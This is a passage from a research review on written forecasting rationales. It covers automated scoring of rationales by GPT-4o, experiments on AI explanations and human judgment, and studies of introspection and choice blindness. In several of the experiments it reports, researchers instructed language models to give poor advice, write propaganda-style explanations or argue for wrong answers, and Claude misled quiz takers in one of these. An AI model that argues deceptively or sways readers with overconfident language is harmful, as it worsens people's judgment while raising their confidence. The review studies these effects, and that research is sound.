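The new score correlated with accuracy at .19 for single forecasts and .51 for forecasters over a season. For a score built the same way from 122 older text measures, including the software measures of comparison classes and dialectical complexity, the correlations were .06 and .39. By the rough conversion used earlier, choosing by the new score would identify the better of two forecasts about 56% of the time and the better of two forecasters about 67% of the time, compared with 52% and 63% for the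 older measures.

GPT-4o was given the probabilities, which the older measures didn't use, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap at forecast level. Thirteen individual patterns correlated more strongly with forecast-level accuracy than the best older measure did, and only a few of the sixty definitions refer to the probability. Still, Karvetski and colleagues don't report how well the probability alone predicts accuracy.

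Of the 36 patterns that correlated with forecaster-level accuracy at p < .001, 34 did so in the direction the researchers had predicted. One exception was complaining that a situation is too complex to forecast, which correlated with slightly better accuracy (r = .12).

The score identifies weak forecasts much better than excellent ones. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score, the lowest group trailed the crowd by 0.13 Brier points on average. That is roughly the gap between a forecast of 41% and a crowd forecast of 20% when the event doesn't happen. The third-lowest group trailed by only 0.04. Above that, accuracy improved by 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. For forecasters, accuracy kept rising with the score, but the largest gain was again in the bottom third.

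Part of this pattern could come from the accuracy measure. If the crowd says 20% and the event doesn't happen, a perfect forecast beats the crowd by only 0.04, while the worst possible one trails it by 0.96. But the same pattern appeared in the 2025 Team Dynamics data, which measured accuracy by each forecast's rank on the question and so didn't have this imbalance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rank rose by 0.07 across the bottom third of scores and by only 0.01 across each of the other thirds.

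A likelier reason is that the patterns concern the form of an argument more than its content. To count as fact-based, a rationale must include details that someone could verify, but the marking procedure has no step for verifying them. A reader can spot a gut feeling, or a number that contradicts the text, from the rationale alone. But when two careful rationales cite different evidence, the better forecast may depend on which evidence is true and relevant, and the patterns are little help in judging that.

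### Is it better than a track record?

A reader who knows a forecaster's past results should usually rely on those. Mellers, Stone and colleagues found in *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) that skill was surprisingly consistent over two years of ACE. Karvetski and colleagues compared track records with the score using 990 cases in which a forecaster was active in consecutive seasons. They fitted the score's weights on the earlier season and tested them on the later one.

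| Indicator | Correlation with accuracy of single forecasts | Correlation with forecasters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | .13 | .70 |
| Average size of updates | .13 | .57 |
| Automated score | .16 | .55 |
| Word count | .03 | .30 |

The score predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the track record did in all three pairs of seasons, but it was much worse than the track record at predicting the accuracy of forecasters. The .55 also partly reflects information outside the rationales, because the model behind it included the number of questions each person answered, and the accuracy measure in this comparison gave good forecasters more credit for answering more questions.

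A track record is also available before the season starts. The forecaster-level score in this test came from rationales written during the same season as the forecasts whose accuracy it predicted, so an organiser would have to wait for enough rationales to accumulate. However, the score works for newcomers with no past results. Karvetski and colleagues tested each indicator separately, so it's unclear how much the score would add to a track record.

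They also tested whether dropping low-scoring forecasts would improve the crowd's forecast. For each question, they took the first thirty forecasts and kept only the top twenty or top ten, ranked by one of the indicators. The crowd's forecast improved most clearly when they chose people by past accuracy or forecaster-level score. Choosing individual forecasts by their own scores did little, especially when the crowd's forecast was the median.

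For example, suppose 25 people give an event a 10% chance and five careless people give it 80%. The mean is about 22%, and removing the careless five lowers it to 10%. The median is 10% with or without them. A score that mainly detects careless forecasts therefore adds little to a method, such as the median, that those forecasts barely affect.

### Does the score depend on the ACE data?

GPT-4o was trained on text written up to October 2023, years after the ACE questions closed. It may therefore have given lower marks to rationales that favored the wrong outcome, such as the six-party talks resuming by 2014. Holding back a fifth of the questions doesn't remove this risk, because information about the outcomes would affect the marks themselves.

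The Team Dynamics questions resolved in summer 2025, so the answers could not have been in GPT-4o's training data. The score's correlations with accuracy there (.16 and .46) were still only slightly lower than those for all of ACE. The two studies measured accuracy differently, so the drop isn't an exact measure of how much hindsight contributed, but hindsight can't account for most of the result.

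Agreeing with a teammate had one of the larger positive weights for forecasters in ACE (+0.025). Only people in teams could do this, and teams, including those of superforecasters, were more accurate than people working alone. The score may therefore have partly reflected team membership, but it still predicted accuracy in Team Dynamics, where people forecast alone.

The choice of language model mattered little. When Karvetski and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mark the rationales, the correlations were .15 and .54. The way they asked for the marks mattered much more. When they had GPT-4o mark a sample of 500 rationales for one pattern at a time instead of all sixty together, it found a clear mismatch between forecast and text in 497 of them. In the original scoring, it had found at least some match in nearly every rationale. The marks depend on which other patterns are on the list,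 so the score would need to be tested again if the list were shortened.

### Would showing these patterns make a forecast better?

All these correlations could arise because able, careful people both forecast well and write in certain ways. Adding a sentence to the North Korean rationale about how long the talks had been suspended would probably raise its mark for statistical reasoning and lower its mark for the inside view. But if the forecast stayed at 2%, its Brier score would be the same.

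An experiment within ACE comes closer to testing cause, because the organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability. The training covered using comparison classes, averaging estimates and avoiding common biases. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that the training improved accuracy. In an appendix to their paper, Karvetski and colleagues compared the rationales of 214 trained and 199 untrained forecasters who joined in the second, third or fourth season.

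The trained forecasters wrote longer rationales, averaging 42.5 words against 29.0. After adjusting for length, five patterns were clearly more common in their writing:

- statistical reasoning
- a blend of statistical and causal reasoning
- forecasting "best practices", such as using past trends and precedents
- news or data that is easy to find
- a fact-based style

The assignment was random, so this is good evidence that the training changed what people wrote and that GPT-4o could detect the change. It's also evidence that the marks reflect more than effort.

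But the trained group was no more accurate in this sample (the difference was 0.01 standard deviations). With groups of this size, that result is consistent with anything from a slight harm to a benefit of about a fifth of a standard deviation, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding. The comparison included only people who wrote rationales, so the training may also have affected who was in it.

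Of the five patterns that increased after the training, only statistical reasoning has any weight in the score, and that weight is 0.001. The training had no clear effect on the patterns that matter most to the score, such as oversimplification and the match between text and number, so the result also doesn't show that those patterns have no effect on accuracy. A better test would train people specifically in them and measure their accuracy afterwards.

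The ACE forecasters also had no reason to tailor their rationales to this score, which didn't exist yet. A rationale based on gut feeling was a useful warning partly because nobody gained anything by disguising it. By Goodhart's law, such warnings would become less reliable if people started rewarding writers or language models for displaying the patterns the score favors.

The closest thing to such pressure in ACE was judging forecasters on their process. Comparing conditions across all four seasons, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues estimate that this accountability lengthened rationales by about 21 words and improved accuracy by 0.04 standard deviations. Probability training added fewer words, about 16, but improved accuracy roughly twice as much.

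## Do persuasive explanations improve or harm the reader's own judgment?

People who consult an AI adviser usually get its answer and reasons together, then make up their own minds. An early experiment suggested that this helps forecasters. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) had 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. Everyone could chat with an AI assistant as they worked. One group was given GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another was given the same model, instructed to neglect base rates and be overconfident. A control group was given a much weaker model, instructed not to forecast.

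People who used the good assistant made forecasting errors 24% smaller than the control group's. Errors were 28% smaller with the assistant designed to give poor advice, but the difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance. The poor assistant's own forecasts were much worse, however. When the researchers asked both assistants directly for a number, the poor one overestimated the arrivals by sea by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one.

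One question, about Bitcoin's hash rate (a measure of the network's computing power), explains much of this odd result. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price, and those with the poor assistant did so less often. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%, but the researchers excluded the question only after seeing the results.

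The study doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, because the assistants provided numbers, reasons and conversation together. It also had no group working without an assistant, so it shows only that people forecast better with either version of GPT-4 Turbo than with a weak chatbot that didn't give forecasts.

There is little later evidence on practising forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared community forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The forecasts moved slightly towards the answers that language models give, but this shift was not statistically significant after controlling for the forecasts' movement towards the actual outcomes (p = .36). The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the small size it estimated. The later forecasts also date from just after 1 February 2023, when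 few people can have been regularly consulting chatbots, so the result is weak evidence about forecasters now.

### Varying only the explanation

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) kept the AI's predictions the same and changed only the text that came with them. The 320 participants each judged 20 cases. Half read tables of facts about secondary school students and decided whether each would pass a class. The other half read about American adults and decided whether each earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time, and learned the correct answer after each case.

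The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four conditions, with 80 people in each:

- **Prediction alone:** no explanation.
- **Neutral explanation:** GPT-4o's answer to a plain request for its reasons.
- **Low persuasion:** a brief explanation in "a persuasive style".
- **Extreme persuasion:** a brief explanation in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style".

GPT-4o expected one student to pass. The neutral explanation was that the student had never failed a class and had missed few days of school. The extreme version included the same facts but ended by calling any doubt "a baseless attack on this student's evident potential".

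Before collecting data, Marusich and colleagues registered three predictions. People would follow the AI more often as the explanations became more persuasive. Accuracy would be about the same with a neutral explanation as with none, lower with low persuasion, and lowest with extreme persuasion. Confidence would be a worse guide to accuracy in the two persuasive conditions.

People followed the AI more often when they had an explanation, but the clearest increase came from the neutral one (p = .03 compared with the prediction alone). The increase for low persuasion was not quite significant, and reliance declined with extreme persuasion, perhaps because people found the propaganda unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = .44), and there was no sign that the explanations affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

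With 80 people per condition and 20 answers from each, the experiment could easily have missed a change in accuracy of two or three percentage points, so the flat accuracy doesn't prove that the explanations made no difference.

Marusich and colleagues ran unplanned analyses to find out why people who relied more on a usually correct adviser didn't clearly benefit. When people saw only the AI's prediction, they followed right predictions noticeably more often than wrong ones. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions by at least as much as on right ones, so people became less discerning. People also took longest to decide after reading the extreme explanations. With the prediction alone, 30% of people were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31% with neutral explanations and 23% and 24% in the persuasive conditions, although this difference could be due to chance.

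GPT-4o was already out of date when the study appeared. The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found a similar pattern of persuasive language across the conditions, but they did not test the new texts on readers.

### When can an explanation help?

Explanations let readers reject wrong predictions only if those predictions come with visibly worse explanations. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. A reader who knows nothing about the subject could accept every answer and also get 70 right. If this reader instead accepted only the answers with convincing explanations and chose the opposite of the rest, they would get more than 70 right only if more than half of the rejected answers were wrong.

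If right and wrong answers have equally convincing explanations, a reader who reverses the answers with unconvincing explanations will get fewer right. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the reader is convinced by 80% of the explanations for both right and wrong answers. The reader follows 56 right answers and 24 wrong ones, and reverses the other 20. This corrects six wrong answers but makes 14 right ones wrong. The reader ends up with 56 + 6 = 62 correct answers, eight fewer than by ignoring the explanations and following every answer.

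Now suppose the explanations convince the reader of 90% of the right answers and only 40% of the wrong ones. The reader follows 63 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and reverses 7 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The reader ends up with 63 + 18 = 81 correct answers, 11 more than by following every answer.

Explanations that are only slightly more convincing for right answers than for wrong ones don't help a reader decide which answers to reverse. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and its explanations convince the reader for 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A reader who reverses every unconvincing answer will be right 56% + 12% = 68% of the time, which is worse than following every answer. Reversing helps only if most of the reversed answers were wrong, so the reader must reject wrong answers at more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times the rate of right ones. If the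 system is right 90% of the time, the rate must be more than nine times as high, so it is harder for a reader to improve on a more accurate adviser by judging its explanations.

Readers who give probabilities can use smaller differences, because they can lower their confidence without switching sides. The table shows the expected Brier score of a reader who learns from experience how often each kind of explanation accompanies a correct answer. A reader who always said 70% would score 0.21.

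| Right answers with convincing explanations | Wrong answers with convincing explanations | Correct answers if the reader reverses the rest | Chance the answer is right: convincing / unconvincing | Best expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 62 | 70% / 70% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 60% | 68 | 76% / 54% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 40% | 81 | 84% / 28% | 0.15 |

Most people don't follow all of a system's answers, so even uninformative explanations can help them. If a system answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a reader who follows 70% of its answers, whether right or wrong, gets 58 correct: 49 by following right answers and 9 by rejecting wrong ones. If explanations raise that rate to 80% for right and wrong answers alike, the total rises to 62 (56 + 6). The reader is no better at spotting mistakes but rejects fewer correct answers.

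This also helps explain why accuracy stayed flat in the experiment. If reliance rises equally on right and wrong predictions, each extra 10 points of reliance adds 4 points of accuracy when the AI is right 70% of the time. If it rises more on wrong predictions, the gain is smaller. A modest increase in reliance would therefore have an effect on accuracy that is hard to detect. Something similar may have happened to the ACE readers, who changed their forecasts more often after reading highly rated rationales, but with no better results.

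### Advice that is wrong half the time

Persuasion is more dangerous when the adviser is often wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted about each question with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

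For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right answer (the truthful condition) or the wrong one (the deceptive condition). The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful. The researchers paid a £5 fee, plus a £10 bonus to each of the 50 most persuasive human persuaders, the 50 most accurate quiz takers with a persuader, and the 25 most accurate quiz takers working alone.

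| | Correct answers, truthful condition | Correct answers, deceptive condition |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone were right 70.2% of the time. Compared with them, people were 12 points more accurate when Claude argued for the truth and 15 points less accurate when Claude argued against it. Human persuaders moved accuracy by 8 points in each direction.

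Truthful arguments from Claude eliminated about 41% of the mistakes quiz takers would have made alone, while its deceptive arguments led them to miss about 22% of the questions they would have got right. The smaller effect of the deceptive arguments may be due more to what people already knew than to any weakness in those arguments, since more than 90% of people working alone gave the correct answer on 12 of the 54 questions. People working alone got more answers right than wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Averaged over the truthful and deceptive conditions, accuracy with Claude was about 69%, slightly below that of people working alone, but average confidence was 79%, compared with 67% for those working alone.

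A third of the questions were forecasts for a date two weeks ahead, such as whether the S&P 500 would close higher than it had that day. Liu and colleagues give accuracy figures for all the questions together and for the quiz without forecasts. Without forecasts, Claude raised accuracy by about 14 points and lowered it by about 19, compared with 8 and 9 for human persuaders. Subtraction suggests that Claude raised accuracy on the forecasts alone by very roughly 9 points and lowered it by very roughly 7.

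This doesn't mean that people are harder to sway about the future. The persuaders couldn't know how the forecasts would turn out, so the researchers gave them the trend over the previous two weeks, which matched the outcome for 14 of the 18 questions. Arguing for the trend on the other four meant arguing for the wrong answer. If persuaders always treated the trend as the truth, this would shrink their average effect on accuracy by almost half, even if people were just as easy to persuade.

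Part of Claude's advantage may have come from sounding certain. Liu and colleagues tested whether five features of the persuaders' language could account for its lead over humans, and only the use of words like "absolutely" and "completely" did. This evidence is correlational, so something else that goes along with such words may be what persuades people. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 used them even more than Claude but was about as persuasive as humans. Persuading forecasters this way would be unfortunate, because extreme confidence was the strongest warning sign of an inaccurate forecast in the ACE rationales.

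Claude's persuasive advantage over humans also shrank over the ten questions. On the first question, people went along with Claude about 13 percentage points more often than with human persuaders, and the gap narrowed by about one point with each later question. Some people may have learned to distrust Claude, but ten short chats are too few to tell whether they would eventually have learned to distinguish its good arguments from its bad ones.

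### Explanations that readers can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only as far as they let people verify the AI's prediction, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. This would account for many of the disappointing results, but it is a little too strict. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation, the explanations reveal wrong answers even though they don't let anyone verify them. Few real systems reveal their mistakes this readily, so verification is usually the more realistic hope.

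The best results come from a task where readers can check the reasoning. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each question contains all the premises, so a careful reader can see whether an explanation follows from them. ChatGPT-5 made the predictions, and the researchers fixed its accuracy at 60%.

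| What people saw | Right predictions they followed | Wrong predictions they corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the model's explanations were 24 points more accurate than people who saw only its predictions, and they were the only group to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%. About two-thirds of the gain came from following right predictions more often, and the rest came from correcting more of the wrong ones. They still left more than half of the model's wrong predictions uncorrected.

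Each condition had only 20 people, so the size of the gain is uncertain. It's also unclear why the experts' explanations helped so much less, since readers could check those against the same premises. Being able to check an explanation may not help readers if it's hard to follow, and people rated the model's explanations as clearer.

In a study of visual puzzles by Cohen and colleagues, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. Twenty-seven people tried to work out the missing panel of a pattern, first on their own, again after seeing an AI's prediction, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the image. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, rated on a five-point scale, barely changed after the prediction (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the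 explanation. In a separate experiment with 100 people, written explanations also did not significantly improve accuracy over the prediction alone.

Forecasts fall somewhere between the logic questions and tasks that readers can't check at all. A reader can look up when North Korea last launched a missile but can't check whether it will launch another.

Giving readers the case for the other side might make bad explanations easier to spot. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this with 192 people who answered difficult two-option questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made people more accurate on questions the model had got wrong but gave no overall advantage. People who mainly need protection from an adviser's mistakes may still want this method, even if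 their average accuracy stays the same.

Having readers do their own research was less promising. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people check GPT-4's long answers online, and gave half of them a research plan written by the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, and the plan gave no overall advantage.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant had outperformed both the assistant and people working alone. They concluded that part of the success probably came from people who had knowledge the model lacked. These people can reject a wrong answer however good its explanation is, but they will have fewer chances to do so as models' knowledge grows. On factual questions, people who talked to the assistant for more than one turn were less likely to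 answer correctly. The longer conversations may not have caused this, since people probably asked more about the questions they found hardest.

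## Do people's written reasons match what drove their judgment?

Mara, the analyst who copied her strike forecast from a prediction market, knew that her rationale was unfaithful, but people also misreport their reasons without realizing it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed earlier experiments, reported several new ones, and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When people have to explain a choice, they work out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would, and this may feel just like remembering.

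In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

In a study closer to forecasting, sixty students estimated how the average student would behave in three experiments, and some of them first learned how one participant had behaved. This case changed their estimates a lot in some experiments and not at all in others, but the students reported relying on it to the same moderate degree every time. A forecaster who writes that she gave some weight to a similar past case may know just as little about how much it changed her forecast.

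The most detailed evidence comes from a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read the file of someone applying to be a crisis counsellor and rated her on four qualities. The researchers randomly varied five details: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it described her as academically outstanding, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Comparing the groups showed how much each detail changed the ratings. The women then estimated how much each detail had influenced them, and observers who had never seen the file guessed how much such details would influence the ratings.

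| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Likability | −.31 | .89 |

The women's reports about intelligence were accurate, which Nisbett and Wilson attributed to a shared understanding of what should count as a sign of intelligence. The observers' guesses were just as accurate (.98), so the women could have been right without introspection. Similarly, if a reader could have guessed a forecaster's reasons from the question alone, those reasons are weak evidence of how the forecaster reached the number.

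Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially bad at noticing the influence of things that did not happen. This could matter a good deal in forecasting, where a forecaster may lower a probability mainly because weeks have passed without news, then cite the last article she read as the reason.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but not which shoppers it influenced. Experiments on "choice blindness" can reveal when an individual's stated reasons cannot be right. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people saw 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

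People noticed the switch immediately in only 13% of 354 trials. Including those who said afterwards that something had seemed wrong, the figure was no more than 26%. Some people explained their choice by a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde, so that feature can't have been the reason for the choice. Other explanations fitted only the original face, such as praise for a smile when the substituted face wasn't smiling. Raters who didn't know which choices were genuine found the explanations of genuine and switched choices equally specific, emotional and certain, so a reader could not have used these qualities to tell them apart.

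The effect also occurs with opinions that people care about. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, had 160 people rate their agreement with 12 moral statements, then secretly reversed the wording of two. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with stronger views caught more of the reversals, but people still missed 31% of the reversals of statements they had rated at either end of the scale.

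Before the 2010 Swedish election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*) altered 113 people's answers to a survey on policies that divided the two main coalitions. People corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. The researchers then added up the answers, and 92% of the participants accepted a total that put them in the opposite camp. Their voting intentions moved towards that camp by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 2 points in a control group with unaltered answers. Justifying a position may therefore affect later judgments, but the false total alone could have caused the shift, since everyone who saw one had also explained altered answers.

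These experiments depend on lying to people about what they chose, so they don't show that people invent their reasons when nobody has deceived them. Johansson and colleagues call that broader conclusion a "radical reading" of their results. But *Depolarizing American voters*, a related study, suggests that people infer their reasons from their recorded answers. A forecaster who has to explain a 20% she entered two months ago may do the same, even if nobody has deceived her.

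### Comparing stated weights with fitted ones

Judgment analysis, also called policy capturing, estimates what influences a judge without relying on the judge's explanation. Researchers collect the judge's decisions on many cases described by the same facts. They then fit a regression,

judgment = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

where each x is a fact about the case and each b is the weight the judge appears to give it. Finally, they compare these weights with the ones the judge reports.

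Suppose Mara's firm asks her to make forecasts for eight invented ports. The ports differ in whether the union has struck recently, whether pay talks have broken down, and whether a prediction market puts the chance of a strike above 50%. Her forecasts are as follows.

| Recent strike | Talks broken down | Market above 50% | Mara's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No | No | 20% |
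| No | Yes | No | 30% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 40% |
| No | No | Yes | 50% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 60% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 70% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 80% |

Her forecasts average 65% when the market is high and 25% when it is low, so the market has a weight of 40 points. The same comparison gives 20 for the talks and 10 for the recent strike. These weights are 57%, 29% and 14% of the total. The firm then asks her to divide 100 points among the three facts according to their importance to her, and she gives 10 to the market, 40 to the talks and 50 to the recent strike, which reverses their true order. The regression can't show whether she is hiding the market's influence or doesn't notice it.

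The ports are invented because the three facts tend to go together at real ports, which makes their separate effects harder to estimate. If the market were high at every port where talks had failed and at no others, a regression could not separate their effects. Real judges are also less consistent than Mara and may respond to things the researchers left out.

How self-aware someone appears also depends on the measure. Many researchers prefer to measure how much of the variation in the judgments each fact explains, which means squaring the weights. Mara's shares then become 76%, 19% and 5%. If she had reported 57%, 29% and 14%, she would look perfectly self-aware on the first measure but somewhat mistaken on the second.

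This problem affects *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968), an early study in which two stockbrokers rated 128 invented companies, each described by 11 factors such as dividend yield and the trend in earnings. The brokers then divided 100 points among the factors by importance. When Slovic measured importance by how far each factor moved the ratings, one broker's stated weights were extremely close to the fitted ones and the other's were less accurate. When he used the share of variation in the ratings that each factor explained, both brokers were far off. Slovic counted this in favour of the first measure because he assumed experts should have some insight into their own weighting. That may be a reasonable way to choose a measure, but the close match then can't also be evidence that the brokers had insight.

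The more accurate broker had picked the 11 factors himself, as the fewest he could comfortably work with, and had given an elaborate rationale for each. But several of the factors had no significant influence on his ratings. The two brokers also thought their approaches were similar, but their ratings correlated at only .32.

Slovic then showed this broker charts of how he had combined some factors. He had preferred a high dividend when profit margins were falling but a low one when they were rising. He explained that a high dividend makes up for poor earnings prospects, whereas a growing company usually keeps its money to invest. This is sensible and may have been his reason all along. But he might have defended the opposite pattern just as fluently if Slovic had shown him a false chart, as people did in the choice-blindness experiments.

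In 1971 Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed research of this kind, most of it on clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. According to Nisbett and Wilson, they concluded that self-insight was poor and that every study able to compare stated and fitted weights had found serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson thought this conclusion was fair, but found it more striking that nearly all the studies had found at least some agreement. They suspected that the professionals were reciting rules they had learned in training. To test this, they proposed asking judges for their weights before they see any cases, or asking them what weights a typical colleague would use. If those answers predict a judge's decisions as well as the weights he reports after judging the cases, his account of his own thinking adds nothing.

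A judge can also accurately report the weights they used when those weights are wrong. In a worked example in *Guessing means*, someone predicts students' final marks from two earlier marks and gives them almost equal weight (.50 and .49), although the final marks depended about twice as much on one as on the other (.71 and .33). If this person said they had weighted the two marks about equally, they would be describing their method accurately.

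### When people get their reasons right

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence does not fully support their most pessimistic conclusions. They looked for situations where people would be wrong about their reasons, though they add that they were no better than their participants at predicting which influences would matter. Critics objected that they never clearly defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of their statistical tests were unsuitable. A reanalysis of the counsellor study found evidence that people had access to their reasons.

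That study's numbers are open to dispute because, as its table shows, each correlation rests on five details. If these were a random sample of possible details, a correlation of .14 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.85 to .91. The correlations also compare averages across many readers, so if the spilled coffee put off one woman and amused another, both could report this correctly without raising the correlation.

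People may also give a correct reason that is incomplete. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later named a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, "Tide"), from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs. They gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide". But half of those who gave the expected answer after memorising the pairs would presumably have done so anyway. For the other half, the word pair may have worked only because the brand was already familiar. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their participants may often have been right that something else mattered more.

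They also accept that people know a great deal about what they paid attention to and what intermediate results they reached. A forecaster can usually say reliably that she read a certain report and worked out a base rate of 5%, but she is less reliable on which of the two lowered her forecast more. Taking notes while working should help, because it leaves less to reconstruct. Slovic describes research in which clinical psychologists and neurologists thought aloud as they made diagnoses, in enough detail for a researcher to build a computer program that simulated their reasoning.

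A reason someone finds after making a judgment can still be a good one. Nisbett and Wilson quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who recalled that an important idea came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, though nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led up to it. A proof he wrote later would establish the result as firmly as one he had worked out first.

Readers can't check a forecast the way they can check a proof, so it matters more how the forecaster found the reasons. The union's past strikes are relevant to the chance of another one, even if Mara looked them up only to defend a number she already had. But someone who looks only for support will nearly always find some, and the reader never sees the facts that person passed over.

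### Reasoning as a tool for argument

In a 2011 article, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that people produce such reasons so easily because reasoning evolved mainly for argument. Speakers use it to persuade, and listeners use it to decide what to believe. In their account, most judgments come from intuition, and people begin to reason when they expect to have to defend one. People look for support for their own side and settle for the first argument that seems good enough, since a listener can always object. They judge other people's arguments more strictly. This would explain why groups often solve logic puzzles that most of their members get wrong alone.

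If they are right, a rationale is closer to a lawyer's case for the forecast than to a record of how the forecaster made it, and readers should expect it to be one-sided. Hall and colleagues link their moral survey to this theory because people used all their skill in argument to defend whichever view they believed was theirs. But the researchers also point out a problem for the idea that moral judgments come mostly from intuition, because the reversed answer should have felt wrong if a gut feeling had produced the original one.

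Another objection to Mercier and Sperber's theory is that people reason when they have no audience, for example to plan a journey or find a mistake in a sum. Mercier and Sperber can reply that people are then using a skill that evolved for debate, but this makes the theory harder to test. Some forecasts also seem to begin with explicit reasoning. ACE's training in comparison classes and other techniques improved accuracy, which would be surprising if forecasters thought of their reasons only after settling on a number.

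The theory also depends on listeners being fairly good at telling strong arguments from weak ones, and the evidence from forecasting is mixed. ACE raters mostly rewarded length and facts, while the Team Dynamics raters did better. Mercier and Sperber have in mind listeners who disagree and can argue back, which doesn't quite describe either group.

### What changes when someone grades the reasoning

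Organisations often judge advisers on their reasoning when outcomes depend too much on luck to be trusted. Much of the earlier research favoured this approach. Chang and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people held accountable for their results clung to failing projects or thought in less complex ways. Most of these studies lasted a single session and used stable tasks, where following good practice reliably leads to good results.

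The ACE accountability experiment lasted ten months and used 137 questions about world events. Chang and colleagues judged some participants on accuracy, some on process, and a hybrid group on both, weighted equally.

| Group judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast (0 to 2) | Viewings after which a reader changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
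| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Readers benefited from process accountability even though the writers' combined forecast was worse. The average gain from each change was similar in every group, but changes were more frequent in the process group, so its total gain per viewing was about 29% larger than the accuracy group's. Chang and colleagues reasonably call this more effective knowledge sharing, but it depended on most changes in the tournament being improvements. If half of the process group's rationales had argued for the wrong answer, as half of Claude's arguments did in the quiz experiment, their extra persuasiveness would have been of little use to readers.

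Individual forecasters in the process and accuracy groups did about equally well on questions that opened early in the season, but the process group fell behind on later ones. Chang and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who must follow approved methods experiment less and so learn less from results. The lack of accuracy scores during the season could have had the same effect.

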